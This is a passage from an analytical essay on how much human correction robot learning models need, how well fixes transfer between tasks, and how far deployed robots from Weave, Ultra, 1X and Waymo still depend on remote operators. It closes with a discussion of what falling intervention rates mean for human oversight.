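FIND and the other methods described so far repeat much of their human work for each task. That work would shrink if corrections transferred, meaning that a fix made for one object, task or robot also reduced failures on others. For example, if an operator shows a robot how to free a jammed blender lid, the fix may also help with jammed lids in other positions, with another task such as closing a flask, or on a different make of arm.

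A general model may also do well at a task without any new corrections, either because its broad training was enough or because people corrected earlier robots on that task and the recordings are in its training data. The two cases look the same in a demonstration, but they require different amounts of human work. If broad training was enough, the task needs no corrections at all. Otherwise, people still have to correct some robot on each new task, though later models benefit from those corrections. To tell the cases apart, a company can train the model again without the old corrections and test whether it still does the task well.

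### Learning from failed and slow attempts

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a single Physical Intelligence model that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes without fine-tuning for any of these tasks. It is about the same size as the company's earlier RECAP model, and the main change is in the prompt. Earlier models received a short description of the task. π0.7 can also receive:

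- the current sub-task, such as "open the fridge door"
- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates
- labels for the speed and quality of the attempt and for any mistakes
- a choice between commanding joint angles and commanding the gripper's position

Training leaves out random parts of this prompt, so the model can work with whichever parts it gets.

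Ai and colleagues keep failed and slow attempts but label them, so that the policy doesn't simply copy them. The speed label is the length of the attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 steps. People score the quality of each attempt from 1 to 5 and mark where the robot made mistakes. A slow attempt at folding a shirt, with a dropped sleeve, might have a speed of 4,000 steps, a quality of 2 and a mistake label around the drop. When the robot works, its prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reached. RECAP's "positive" label works similarly, but a value function assigns it, whereas people do much of the labelling for Ai and colleagues.

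Ai and colleagues tested the labels on T-shirts and shorts. They trained eight models, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the operators' recordings. Adding poorer recordings could make the model worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving up to the full set.

### Absorbing earlier corrections

On the four tasks from the RECAP experiments, π0.7 matched the company's separately trained specialist policies and was faster than them on mixed laundry and boxes. On its own, this might suggest that the 720 corrected trials on box assembly were unnecessary.

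The training data support the opposite conclusion. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on human interventions during robots' attempts and on data from the specialist models' reinforcement learning. For boxes, mixed laundry and espresso, that reinforcement learning had included hundreds of trials with corrections. Ai and colleagues call this a kind of "distillation", in which the general model gains the specialists' abilities. A version trained without the robots' autonomous evaluation attempts did worse on all four tasks, especially in speed.

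π0.7 mostly absorbed the earlier work on these tasks. It is less clear how much of this came from corrections, because the experiment removed all the autonomous attempts together and did not test the corrections separately. On T-shirts and shorts, the specialist had practised without corrections, so π0.7's gains there probably came from the robot's own practice and people's judgements of it.

Absorbing still saves a lot of work, because one model replaces four and nobody has to correct the espresso robot again for the next model.

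### An unfamiliar arm and unfamiliar tasks

The best evidence that broader training can avoid the need for new corrections comes from folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Most of the company's folding data came from a pair of shorter, lighter arms, and none came from the UR5e arms. With generated pictures in its prompt, π0.7 folded shirts on them in 80% of attempts. People controlling the light arms often tilt the gripper to hold the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth vertically, which suits the larger arms better.

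Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt on the UR5e, made three attempts each without practising first. Ai and colleagues put their success rate at 80.6%, although 30 trials cannot give exactly that figure. π0.7 is therefore about as good as an expert's first attempts, but the experts would presumably improve with practice. Its success rate would also be too low for a laundry that needed 99%.

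π0.7 also managed some short tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a cooker and spinning a desk fan. Ai and colleagues excluded from training whatever robots had done in tests of generalization, so the model had not practised on the tests. Success rates on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, were between 60% and 80%, compared with often more than 90% on familiar ones. Variety in the training data seems to matter here. Removing the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt these short tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

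With so much training data, it is hard to be sure that a task is new to the model. After a long search for examples resembling its air-fryer test, the company found two recordings of a robot handling an air fryer's basket, plus some from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may be recombining parts of what it has seen, and argue that generalization consists of such recombination. For a company concerned with operator hours, it matters little whether the model is recombining familiar parts or doing something new, as long as the robot does the job.

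Even a 60% success rate could reduce the need for corrections. FIND started at 55% and the banana-pushing robots at about 63%, and both improved without anyone showing them the right movement. If broad training reliably gives robots similar success rates on new tasks, they could make much of the remaining improvement by practising, at least where mistakes do little harm. Ai and colleagues mention this as future work. Physical Intelligence opened a test service in October 2026 that lets customers upload data and fine-tune its latest models, so some customers evidently still need training on their own tasks.

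### Correcting a robot in words

π0.7 still needs step-by-step help with long unfamiliar tasks. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement of the model, a robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer completes part of the job after a few false starts. It does much better when a person gives it one step at a time, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues also coached robots through emptying the air fryer and toasting a bagel. Such tasks can take up to five minutes.

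In this coaching, the person corrects the robot without controlling the arm. Ai and colleagues also used the instructions to train a second network that generates the next instruction from the scene. On five tasks, the robot then did roughly as well on its own as it had with a live coach, without any new teleoperation.

A coach needs no headset or control arms and doesn't have to be good at driving a robot. But the coach has to follow the whole attempt, so a five-minute task takes five minutes of a person's attention, compared with 10 seconds of control in the T-shirt example. Coaching therefore saves time only once the second network takes over. It also works only if the robot can already carry out each step.

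*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human coach with a vision-language model and tested this only in simulated kitchens. It studied a VLA and a world action model, which predicts future video frames along with its movements. The two policies succeeded on 86.2% and 79.2% of single steps, but they often stalled partway through longer tasks. From a stalled position, 97% of continued attempts made no progress within 320 steps. Telling the policy the correct next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step.

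The share of stalled robots that completed the next step rose by 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%, and most stayed stalled over that period, so the effect was smaller than that multiple suggests. The content of the instruction mattered, since rephrasing the original task hardly helped and naming the wrong step lowered success on the whole task.

Tao and colleagues then had the coach guide the world action model through 18 long tasks and kept the 694 successful attempts. Before training on them, they replaced the coach's instructions with the original task instruction so that the policy would learn to take the steps unprompted. Its success rate in new kitchens without a coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. The coach that guided those attempts received a text description of the simulated scene. Training on attempts guided by a coach that saw only camera images gave 56.8%. Training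 on the same amount of extra human demonstration data gave 49.4%, and training on the policy's uncoached successes gave 51.9%.

Nobody had to correct the robot during this process, but the coach chose each next step from a ready-made list for the task, and the simulator determined which attempts had succeeded. The tests used the same 18 tasks as the coaching, so they show transfer to new kitchens but do not show whether the robot would need less help with a new task.

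### One sentence for many attempts

Coaching in words can also be much briefer. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) asked which failures a person could fix with one written sentence. They first sorted the failures of two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions into categories. The table shows the share of failing instructions in each.

| Failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
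|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction | Takes the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle of the row | 47% | 50% |
| Wrong object | Takes a can when asked for the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Misjudged movement | Reaches the right object but grasps too shallowly | 23% | 22% |
| Abandoned plan | Completes the first step but not the second | 5% | 7% |

CorrectVLA handles only misjudged movements. A person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a rough size and a time window. On later attempts, the software adds a small downward movement to the policy's commands between seconds 1 and 2, and the policy does everything else as before.

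In simulation, Kwon and colleagues retried failed attempts with the correction, which recovered 65 of 139 failures on tasks the policy had trained on and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. They did not test how many would have succeeded if retried without the correction, so some recoveries may be luck.

Moving the base of a real arm also made it miss its grasps. Corrections raised success from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two set-ups with a familiar object, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. The robot never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, with or without correction, because the problem there was its plan.

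Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write and served ten trials, so it took four to eight seconds of human time per trial. But each failing set of ten trials needed its own sentence, so these corrections seem to have fitted one arrangement of the robot and the object more than the task. Kwon and colleagues say that their method does not learn, and that every new task or change of set-up needs a new sentence.

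Reusing a correction on every attempt can also do harm. Kwon and colleagues express its effect on the success rate as

gain = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

Here p is the failure rate without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction turns into successes, and β is the share of successes that it spoils. A robot putting a mug in a microwave failed 9 times in 50, so p was 18%. Replaying the correction on all 50 attempts rescued 5 of the 9 failures but spoiled 8 of the 41 successes, for a net loss of three successes. By the formula, a correction helps only if p is greater than β / (ρ + β), or 26% in this case. Unless β falls too, a fixed correction that helps a weak policy becomes harmful once the policy improves.

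The same calculation applies to CoachSI's automatic coach. When Tao and colleagues left the coach on during the tests, the untrained policy's success rate fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. With the coach, the policy completed 28.7% of the attempts it had failed alone, so it must have failed more than 40% of those it had completed alone. Some of those failures may be due to chance, since the policy would also fail some of the same attempts if it ran again without a coach.

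Kwon and colleagues also asked GPT-5 mini, a small general model, to write the same kind of correction from the same video. It recovered none of the failures in up to ten tries. They doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap, citing a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly and misjudged lift heights and timing even when it seemed to understand the task. In CoachSI, by contrast, a model that saw only images achieved 91% of the gain from a coach that always named the right step. The two studies use different tasks and models, but they suggest that software is already good at choosing the next step and still worse than people at judging how far off a movement was.

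### Turning takeovers into a rule

A correction would spoil fewer successes if it applied only when the robot was about to fail. *OopsieRecover* does this by turning a few takeovers, and the operator's explanations of them, into a rule with a condition attached. If the operator explains that the mug should not hit the coffee machine's steam handle, for example, a vision-language model uses this and the recording to write a rule of the form

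cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 where the rule applies and 0 elsewhere. The correction term measures the severity of the behavior the operator wanted to prevent, and the task term, weighted by λ, keeps the robot working towards its goal.

Suppose the rule applies when the mug is within 20 centimetres of the machine, and its correction term is the number of centimetres by which the mug's clearance falls below 5. Before the takeover, the clearance shrank from 4 to 3 to 1 centimetre, which gives scores of 1, 2 and 4. While the operator was in control, it stayed above 5, which gives a score of 0. *OopsieRecover* accepts a rule only if the robot's behaviour before the takeover scores worse on average than the operator's. Otherwise the vision-language model revises the rule, up to a fixed number of times. The lowest score before the takeover becomes the trigger, so here the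 rule takes effect when the clearance drops below 4 centimetres.

On later attempts, the vision-language model finds the mug and the handle in the new scene. Once the score passes the trigger, the software takes several possible movements from the unchanged VLA, predicts where each would move the mug, and carries out the one it rates best.

The trigger is sensitive to the most cautious operator because, when several takeovers concern the same problem, the system uses the lowest score from any of them. If one operator had taken over with the mug still 4.9 centimetres away, the rule would take effect almost as soon as the clearance fell below 5 centimetres. Further takeovers can only lower the trigger unless the model rewrites the rule.

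The simulated tests covered three kitchen tasks, with five to eight corrections each. Fine-tuning the VLA on these corrections in the usual way helped when the objects were exactly where they had been during the correction, but did not generalize when they moved or the kitchen changed. The rules worked in both cases. Three tasks on a real arm, including loading a coffee pod, received three to six corrections each. With the rules, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

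The most direct test of transfer used a single correction about the steam handle. In ten new scenes, a person steered the arm towards the handle to provoke the mistake, and the rule prevented a collision every time. This is promising, but a rule that failed one time in ten would still have about a 35% chance of preventing all ten collisions.

These rules describe positions, so they can't specify how hard to press or whether a surface is slippery. The software also chooses from a limited set of movements, mostly the VLA's own, so it can't produce a recovery outside that set. The reported tests vary object positions and surroundings within each task, so they don't show that a rule learned with a coffee machine would help with a kettle.

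Grouping failures is another way to make one fix cover more cases, and it may not need an operator. In *Agentic-Teacher* (2026), an AI agent finds when each failed attempt went wrong and groups attempts that need similar repairs. Coding agents then write and test a repair program for each group, and the repaired attempts become training data for the VLA. If 20 rare failures belong to the same group, one repair could cover all of them, so the long tail of failures would need fewer separate repairs.

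### When one fix damages another

All of this assumes that a new fix leaves the old ones intact. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this on real robots in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* They fine-tuned π0.5 on five one-arm tasks and, separately, on five two-arm tasks, including stacking, hanging and folding. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give credit for partly finished tasks.

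| Training method | One-arm tasks, average | First one-arm task | Two-arm tasks, average | First two-arm task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | 97.5 | 83.2 | 80.0 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 20.0 | 38.3 | 0.0 |
| One after another, replaying old data | 97.2 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 |

Replay mixes some recordings of earlier tasks into each new round of training, and with it the robot kept its old skills. Without replay, a robot that had mastered the first one-arm task scored 20 on it after learning four more. Keeping 2% of the one-arm recordings, or about ten per task, was enough to prevent any average loss, while keeping about one per task led to a 9-point loss.

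The results also contain some evidence of transfer. With replay, models scored an average of about 10 points higher on a newly learned task than models trained on that task alone. Much of the one-arm gain probably came from a single task, on which models scored 52 when trained on it alone and 96 after the full sequence. Zhu and colleagues used full demonstrations of different tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage a handful of corrections would do.

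Other studies found much less forgetting, including *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little or no forgetting when a VLA learns tasks one after another by reinforcement learning on its own attempts and only a small set of added weights is trained.

Zhu and colleagues reply that both studies used simulated tasks, which resemble one another more than real ones do and may already be in the models' pre-training data. They also object that the studies scaled the robot's movements using data from all the tasks, which gives the model information about tasks it hasn't reached yet. These objections are reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues tested training on demonstrations, and the gentler combination in *Simple Recipe Works* might also forget less on real robots. *Information-Theoretic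 Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment* (2026) traces forgetting to a gradual drift in how the model links images, instructions and movements. It reduces forgetting by limiting that drift, but it too was tested on a simulated benchmark.

CorrectVLA and *OopsieRecover* avoid forgetting by leaving the VLA unchanged, but corrections stored outside the model can still conflict. If two of *OopsieRecover*'s rules apply at once, the system adds their weighted costs. A rule that keeps the mug away from the steam handle and another that moves it closer to the nozzle could produce a compromise that satisfies neither. An engineer can check every pair by hand when there are six rules, but 1,000 rules make almost half a million pairs.

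Updating the model itself also requires checks, even with replay, because the surest way to know whether a robot can still do a task, such as making espresso, is to test it. Testing 1,000 tasks 20 times each, at two minutes per attempt, would take about 670 robot-hours after every update, and a person or an automated system would have to judge the results. Twenty attempts would also often miss small losses. A robot whose success rate on a task had fallen from 99% to 95% would still succeed in all 20 attempts more than a third of the time.

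## How far deployed robots still depend on remote operators

A laboratory would need weeks of extra trials to show that a robot had kept its skills after an update, but a deployed robot produces that evidence during normal work. A robot that packs 150 orders an hour needs only 20 hours to make the 3,000 attempts required to test for a failure rate of one in a thousand. Companies that run robots for paying customers should therefore know better than anyone how much human help these machines still need, but they publish very little of this information.

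The table compares four services. Three sell robots that handle objects, and the fourth, Waymo's driverless taxis, has been running longer and on a larger scale. All the figures come from the companies themselves.

| Company | The robot's job | Who helps from a distance | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weave | Folding laundry | Remote specialists | 50% fewer interventions | Interventions per full load, with and without Weave's data in pre-training |
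| Ultra | Packing online orders | A remote intervention team | 96.4% autonomy | Undefined; one shift at one site |
| 1X | Housework | A company employee whom the owner lets in | None | – |
| Waymo | Driving passengers | Agents who advise the car | About 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles | Agents on duty at one time, not how often cars ask for help |

### Laundry and parcels

Weave and Ultra each wrote about their own robots for *The Physical Intelligence Layer*, a web page that Physical Intelligence (2026) published to show what its models can do for other companies. Both used π0.6 with ordinary fine-tuning, without the reinforcement learning that produced π*0.6.

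Weave's robots fold clothes for a laundromat in San Francisco and for other businesses nearby, and the Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that a few homes have them too. Remote specialists step in to get what Weave calls "presentable final folds". The number of these rescues depends on how strict the customer is as well as on how well the robot folds.

Weave measures autonomy as a percentage of total time and says that π0.6 raised it significantly over the previous model, π0.5. Its more informative comparison is between two fine-tuned versions of π0.6, one of which also had Weave's own recordings in its pre-training data. That version needed half as many interventions per full load and had 42% fewer cases of two or more missed grasps in a row.

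This suggests that a customer's recordings help more when they are used to train the general model than when they are used only for fine-tuning. Weave doesn't report what share of its recordings came from interventions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from corrections. The data also came from the same business that ran the test, so the result doesn't show that another laundry company would benefit.

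Halving the number of interventions doesn't necessarily halve the operators' work. If a load needs ten 10-second fixes and ten one-minute fixes, a model that removes all the short ones cuts the number of interventions by 50% but the time spent on them by only 14%. Weave reports autonomy for the change from π0.5 to π0.6 and interventions for the change in pre-training data, so the two results can't be combined into one measure of human time. Weave's chart of interventions runs from 0 to 20 per load, so even the better version probably still needed several.

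Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses, working with varied items, floppy packaging and other companies' machinery. It has robots at work across the United States and says it is moving towards hundreds of deployments. Its headline figure comes from an unbroken video of a robot packing real orders "for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy", but Ultra doesn't define autonomy.

If the 96.4% figure refers to time, a person controlled the robot for the other 3.6% of the shift, or about 17 minutes out of eight hours. The ceiling of 27 robots per operator is based on this reading. The figure could also refer to the share of orders handled without help. At 150 items an hour, which is within the range of Ultra's throughput chart, the robot would handle 1,200 items in the shift and need help with about 43. If each of those took a minute of an operator's time, the operator would be busy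 for 43 minutes, and one person could cover at most 11 such robots.

It is also a single shift, in a video that Ultra chose to publish. A one-month average over Ultra's whole fleet would be much better evidence, particularly if it included the sites that opened that month. Ultra also has a separate chart of success rates, but in its account it doesn't say whether an order counts as a success when a remote worker rescues it and the customer still gets the right parcel.

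Physical Intelligence wants its models to look useful and its partners want to attract customers, so neither had much reason to include an unflattering chart. Both partners do openly acknowledge that their robots still need people. Ultra says its intervention system steps in "when the model stumbles" to keep thousands of orders correct, and that the same interventions provide data for the next model. It is therefore hard to say whether Ultra pays for interventions to keep orders correct or to collect training data.

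### Remote experts in the home

1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to 1X, owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". The expert is in charge from the start of the session, whereas at Weave and Ultra the policy works until a person interrupts it. The 1X session is therefore closer to teleoperation that also serves as a demonstration.

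1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, says operators at the company's headquarters can take over its NEO robot for jobs such as ironing or emptying the dishwasher, either when the customer asks or when the robot's autonomy fails (Infobae, 2026, summarizing reporting by *MIT Technology Review*).

NEO is still slow and clumsy at chores even when a person controls it. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article on the robot, describes an early press test in which a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of NEO's movements. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher. *ROVE* found that its operators were similarly clumsy when controlling humanoids. The robot's body and the operator's view limit what remote control can do, so a humanoid may fail at a chore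 even after an operator takes over.

According to SMARTmania, the experts are 1X employees in the United States, who can connect only at a time the owner has set and after the owner lets them in by voice or by phone. While an expert is connected, light rings at the robot's ears change colour. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Owners can also drive the robot themselves with a headset.

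These protections have limits, as SMARTmania points out. Blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. The appointments also suit planned chores better than accidents. If NEO knocks over a vase while the owner is in a meeting, the water stays on the floor unless the owner answers the phone and lets an operator connect. 1X could remove this delay by asking for standing permission, but then a stranger could look into the home at any time.

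1X wants the sessions partly for the data. Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to supply data from their homes, because the company can't improve the robot without it. But sharing is optional, and 1X promises that the robot works for owners who opt out. Those owners may therefore get help from experts without contributing data to the next model.

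The Los Angeles Times reported that by May 2026, 1X had 10,000 preorders for NEO and expected its first shipment later in the year. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* gives December as the target and says that 1X hadn't specified which functions would work without human help at launch. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027, according to SMARTmania. Published accounts of NEO therefore describe plans and demonstrations, not months of use in customers' homes, and 1X has given no autonomy rate.

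The preorders give an idea of the possible workload. If each of 10,000 owners booked one hour with an expert per week (an invented figure), 1X would need 250 people working 40 hours a week, not counting breaks or quiet periods. If an expert costs the company $30 an hour, one hour a week costs about $130 a month per robot, roughly a quarter of the $499 subscription. An hour a day costs over $900 a month, so the company would lose money on an owner who used that much help.

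1X says that this dependence will shrink. According to its press release, NEO is starting to learn on its own, using a world model, and can now produce actions "across countless scenarios". The claim would be easier to assess with a failure rate. In a later video, from July, showing NEO's new hands, engineers had pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements, according to *WIRED* reporting cited by 钟 (2026) in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, an article on a Chinese technology site. The video can show what the hands are physically able to do, but not how well the robot uses them by itself.

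### Advising cars instead of driving them

Waymo has offered driverless rides since 2020, so it is an example of what happened to one company's remote staff after years of growth. Cars are easier to automate than robot arms in some respects, since they mostly avoid touching things and can often pull over when a situation is unclear.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that on 17 February about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, counting parked and charging cars. Waymo also reports that its cars drive over four million miles and give over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour supports about 340 miles and 34 rides. Assuming the cars average 15 miles an hour, about 23 are in motion for each agent on duty.

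Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock also takes about 300 people, each working 40 hours a week. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, published in September 2026, treats the 70 as Waymo's total remote staff. It gives a newer fleet size of over 3,800 vehicles and reports that each depot also has about 70 on-site workers who park, charge and clean the cars and deal with technical faults. One of them, employed by a contractor, earned $29 an hour. Their work is the equivalent of resets in robotics, and better driving software won't reduce the cleaning.

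Waymo's remote agents advise its cars but don't drive them. A car sends a question, such as whether it can go around an obstacle, and keeps driving while it waits for an answer. The agent may suggest a path, which the car can follow, delay or reject. Remote takeovers at Waymo are therefore close to zero by design, however often the cars request help. Advising a car this way is more like clicking on the right parcel for a robot to pick than driving the robot's arm.

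In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop autonomous vehicles how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that a driverless truck should remain safe if nobody answers its call, for example by pulling off the motorway. Waymo replied that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. It withheld the number of requests and the operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, but its staff and fleet figures allow a rough estimate of the ratio.

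Even a disclosed number can mislead without a common definition of what it counts. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day, while the company reported only 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The letter says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The two figures may count different events, in which case a car could get help throughout the day without adding to the official total.

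Remote help can also cause mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Every company had assured the senator that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that a car's ability to reject advice doesn't guarantee safety, particularly when the car needs help because it can't make sense of the scene.

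Companies also differ in how much control they give remote workers. Tesla allows its staff to drive a robotaxi remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, starting from a standstill. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but says that nobody has used it outside training. Its most experienced agents mainly handle collisions, towing and contact with the police. Even they sometimes need a person at the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car during an emergency. He took about 30 seconds to get in and nearly another minute, while in contact with the company, to switch off the autonomous system and drive to a nearby garage.

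Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves calls to another centre or offers fewer robotaxis. It can therefore reduce N when the load N·λ·h approaches the number of people on duty. A warehouse would find it harder to run fewer robots, because its orders still have to go out.

Waymo's approach may suit robots that handle objects once most of their remaining failures are poor choices. Advice takes seconds, so it lowers h and lets one agent serve many machines. But like the spoken coaching of π0.7, it helps only if the robot can already make the right movement. A laundry robot that keeps pinching two layers of cloth will still need someone who can move its hands.

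Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the industry keeps expecting to stop needing remote assistants soon, and that this was as wrong in 2026 as it had been the year before. He thinks the useful question is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's figures partly fit both his argument and the companies', because requests per mile can fall, as Waymo says they have, while a growing fleet still needs people on duty around the clock.

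### The people at the controls

Much of the human work happens before a robot reaches a customer. The Los Angeles Times profiled Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at the San Francisco start-up Encord, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a pair of robot arms. After each pour, he resets the task by emptying the mug back into the pot by hand. He repeats this hundreds of times, sometimes with the mug moved or other objects on the counter. Flores said that the repetition can cause some discomfort and that people underestimate the thought involved.

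One Encord pilot deletes the recording when he spills. This is understandable, because Encord sells the recordings and its customers want good examples, but deleting the failed attempts also removes the moments after a mistake. Hu and colleagues blamed the absence of such moments for the plateau in cloned policies. If data companies deliver only clean attempts, their customers may later have to pay operators to demonstrate recoveries that pilots had already performed in the deleted recordings.

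Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for its data. At that price, the 66 hours people spent driving robots for each task in *Learning while Deploying* would cost $66,000. A company that trains its own staff would presumably pay less, but at anything near that price, corrections made during paid work seem much cheaper because they cost only the operator's time.

Other companies spread the work across countries. Tutor Intelligence has a hall of 100 robots in Massachusetts that collect movement data for its robot Sonny. Ten of its remote operators work in Boston and the rest in Mexico and the Philippines. Gatsby, a cleaning service in San Francisco, had a worker in Mexico control a humanoid as it cleaned an American home. Its co-founder said that precise hand and arm movements were still very hard. China has more than 40 state-owned centres where people train robots by demonstrating movements.

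Gatsby differs from the other examples because its business makes sense even if the robot has no autonomy. The company saves money if a worker in a low-wage country can clean a San Francisco house through a robot. Infobae reports a warning from *MIT Technology Review* that apparent autonomy could disguise this kind of outsourcing.

Cheaper operators also weaken a company's incentive to make its robots need less help. Suppose an operator costs $30 an hour in the United States and $6 abroad, and a robot needs a person for 3.6% of its working time. Moving the job abroad cuts the cost of help from $1.08 to about 22 cents per robot-hour. To save as much with operators in the United States, the company would have to reduce the human share to about 0.7% by removing four-fifths of the interventions. These wages are invented, but any large gap has a similar effect. Relocation also takes a few months,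 whereas nobody knows how long it would take to remove that many interventions.

Customers and investors often can't see the remote operators' work. When Tesla showed its Optimus humanoids pouring drinks at an event in October 2024, people remotely controlled some of what the robots did, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage, SMARTmania reports. 1X was more open about the remote operation in NEO's press test and promotes its experts as a selling point. Exaggerated claims of autonomy can also lead to large damages. Infobae mentions a Miami jury's award of about $240 million over a fatal crash, in a case about how Tesla had promoted its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. But that driver was meant to stay alert, so the case doesn't settle what a company must say about a remote worker.

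Demonstration videos could help viewers by showing continuously whether a person is in control, as NEO's ear lights do in the home. For deployments, companies could report total human hours per robot-hour across every site and every day of a stated period, including time spent watching, resetting and waiting for calls. None of the companies in the table publishes this figure.

### Reasons to keep operators and reasons to want fewer

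Companies keep remote operators because customers pay for finished work. If a robot succeeds 95% of the time, the warehouse still needs the other 5% done, so Ultra's remote team completes it. Remote help also lets a company start selling before its policy is good enough to work alone. 钟 interprets 1X's strategy as doing part of the work with AI, leaving the rest to remote operators, and getting into homes early enough to collect data.

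Robots also depend on remote operators for training data. Encord's head of robot learning, Vineeth Velmurugan, calls recordings of people controlling robots "super important" for the next stage, in which robots will learn to correct their own mistakes. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen told the Los Angeles Times that even as robots master harder tasks, they will need people for "some exception handling when they get things wrong". The company is setting up a remote operations centre in California, where hundreds of operators will learn where robots fail, and may then move the work abroad or to the Midwest. Encord would profit if Hansen is right, which is a reason to discount his forecast a little, but it is also spending money to prepare for that future.

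Remote operators cost money for as long as the robot works, and interventions slow it down. Ultra credits π0.6 with higher throughput and "less fatigue for our remote intervention team". Waymo expects remote assistance requests per mile to keep falling and says its staffing will change accordingly. That could mean fewer agents or only slower hiring, depending on how fast the fleet grows.

Connection delay also limits what remote operators can do. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. It says it doesn't drive its cars remotely partly because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A robot arm that receives 50 commands a second would carry out about 25 of them during a half-second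 round trip, before counting the operator's reaction time. That hardly matters when the robot is handling a shirt lying still on a table, but the operator would see a glass sliding off the edge too late to catch it. Companies whose robots handle fragile or hot things are therefore under more pressure to make the robot itself react or to keep a person in the room.

Privacy adds to the pressure for autonomy more in homes than in warehouses. New Atlas reports that in NEO's Expert Mode, a company employee sees into the home through the robot's cameras. Some buyers will refuse this, so the robot will be useful to them only for what it can do alone. 1X therefore has a commercial reason to improve NEO's autonomy first in the chores where people least want to be watched, such as cleaning a bathroom or bedroom. But owners are also least likely to let 1X collect data in those rooms.

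Companies keep operators mainly to teach the policy and to finish jobs the robot fails at, and the need for teaching ends first. The first hundred corrections of a double-layer pinch teach the policy a lot and the ten-thousandth teaches it almost nothing, but the customer still wants the shirt folded. If a failure persists after the company has stopped learning much from it, the operator is only providing a service, and what the customer pays has to cover the cost. The company can then work on the failure, move the operator somewhere cheaper, or stop offering the jobs on which the robot fails most often.

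## What fewer interventions mean for human oversight

A company may still need operators after it has stopped learning anything new from their corrections. A laundry robot that folds well enough to need no more training can still catch someone's sleeve in its gripper, and a person has to be able to stop it. Oversight is a person's ability and authority to notice, stop or overrule what the robot does. Oversight and correction can each exist without the other. A shop assistant with an emergency button can stop the robot without knowing how to fold a shirt. An engineer who trains the next policy on last week's recordings helps correct the robot's later behavior but can't stop a robot that is working now.

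A person doesn't need to be better than a robot at its job to have the authority to stop it. A parent may stop a robot that is vacuuming perfectly because the baby has just fallen asleep. Waymo's remote agents have less authority than that parent, because the car can reject their advice.

Companies such as Weave present falling intervention rates as progress. Lower rates usually are a sign of progress in teaching robots, but they can be good or bad for human oversight.

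### What a falling intervention rate can show

The number of interventions depends on the operator as well as the robot:

interventions per hour = (times the robot gets into trouble) × (share the operator notices) × (share of those in which the operator steps in)

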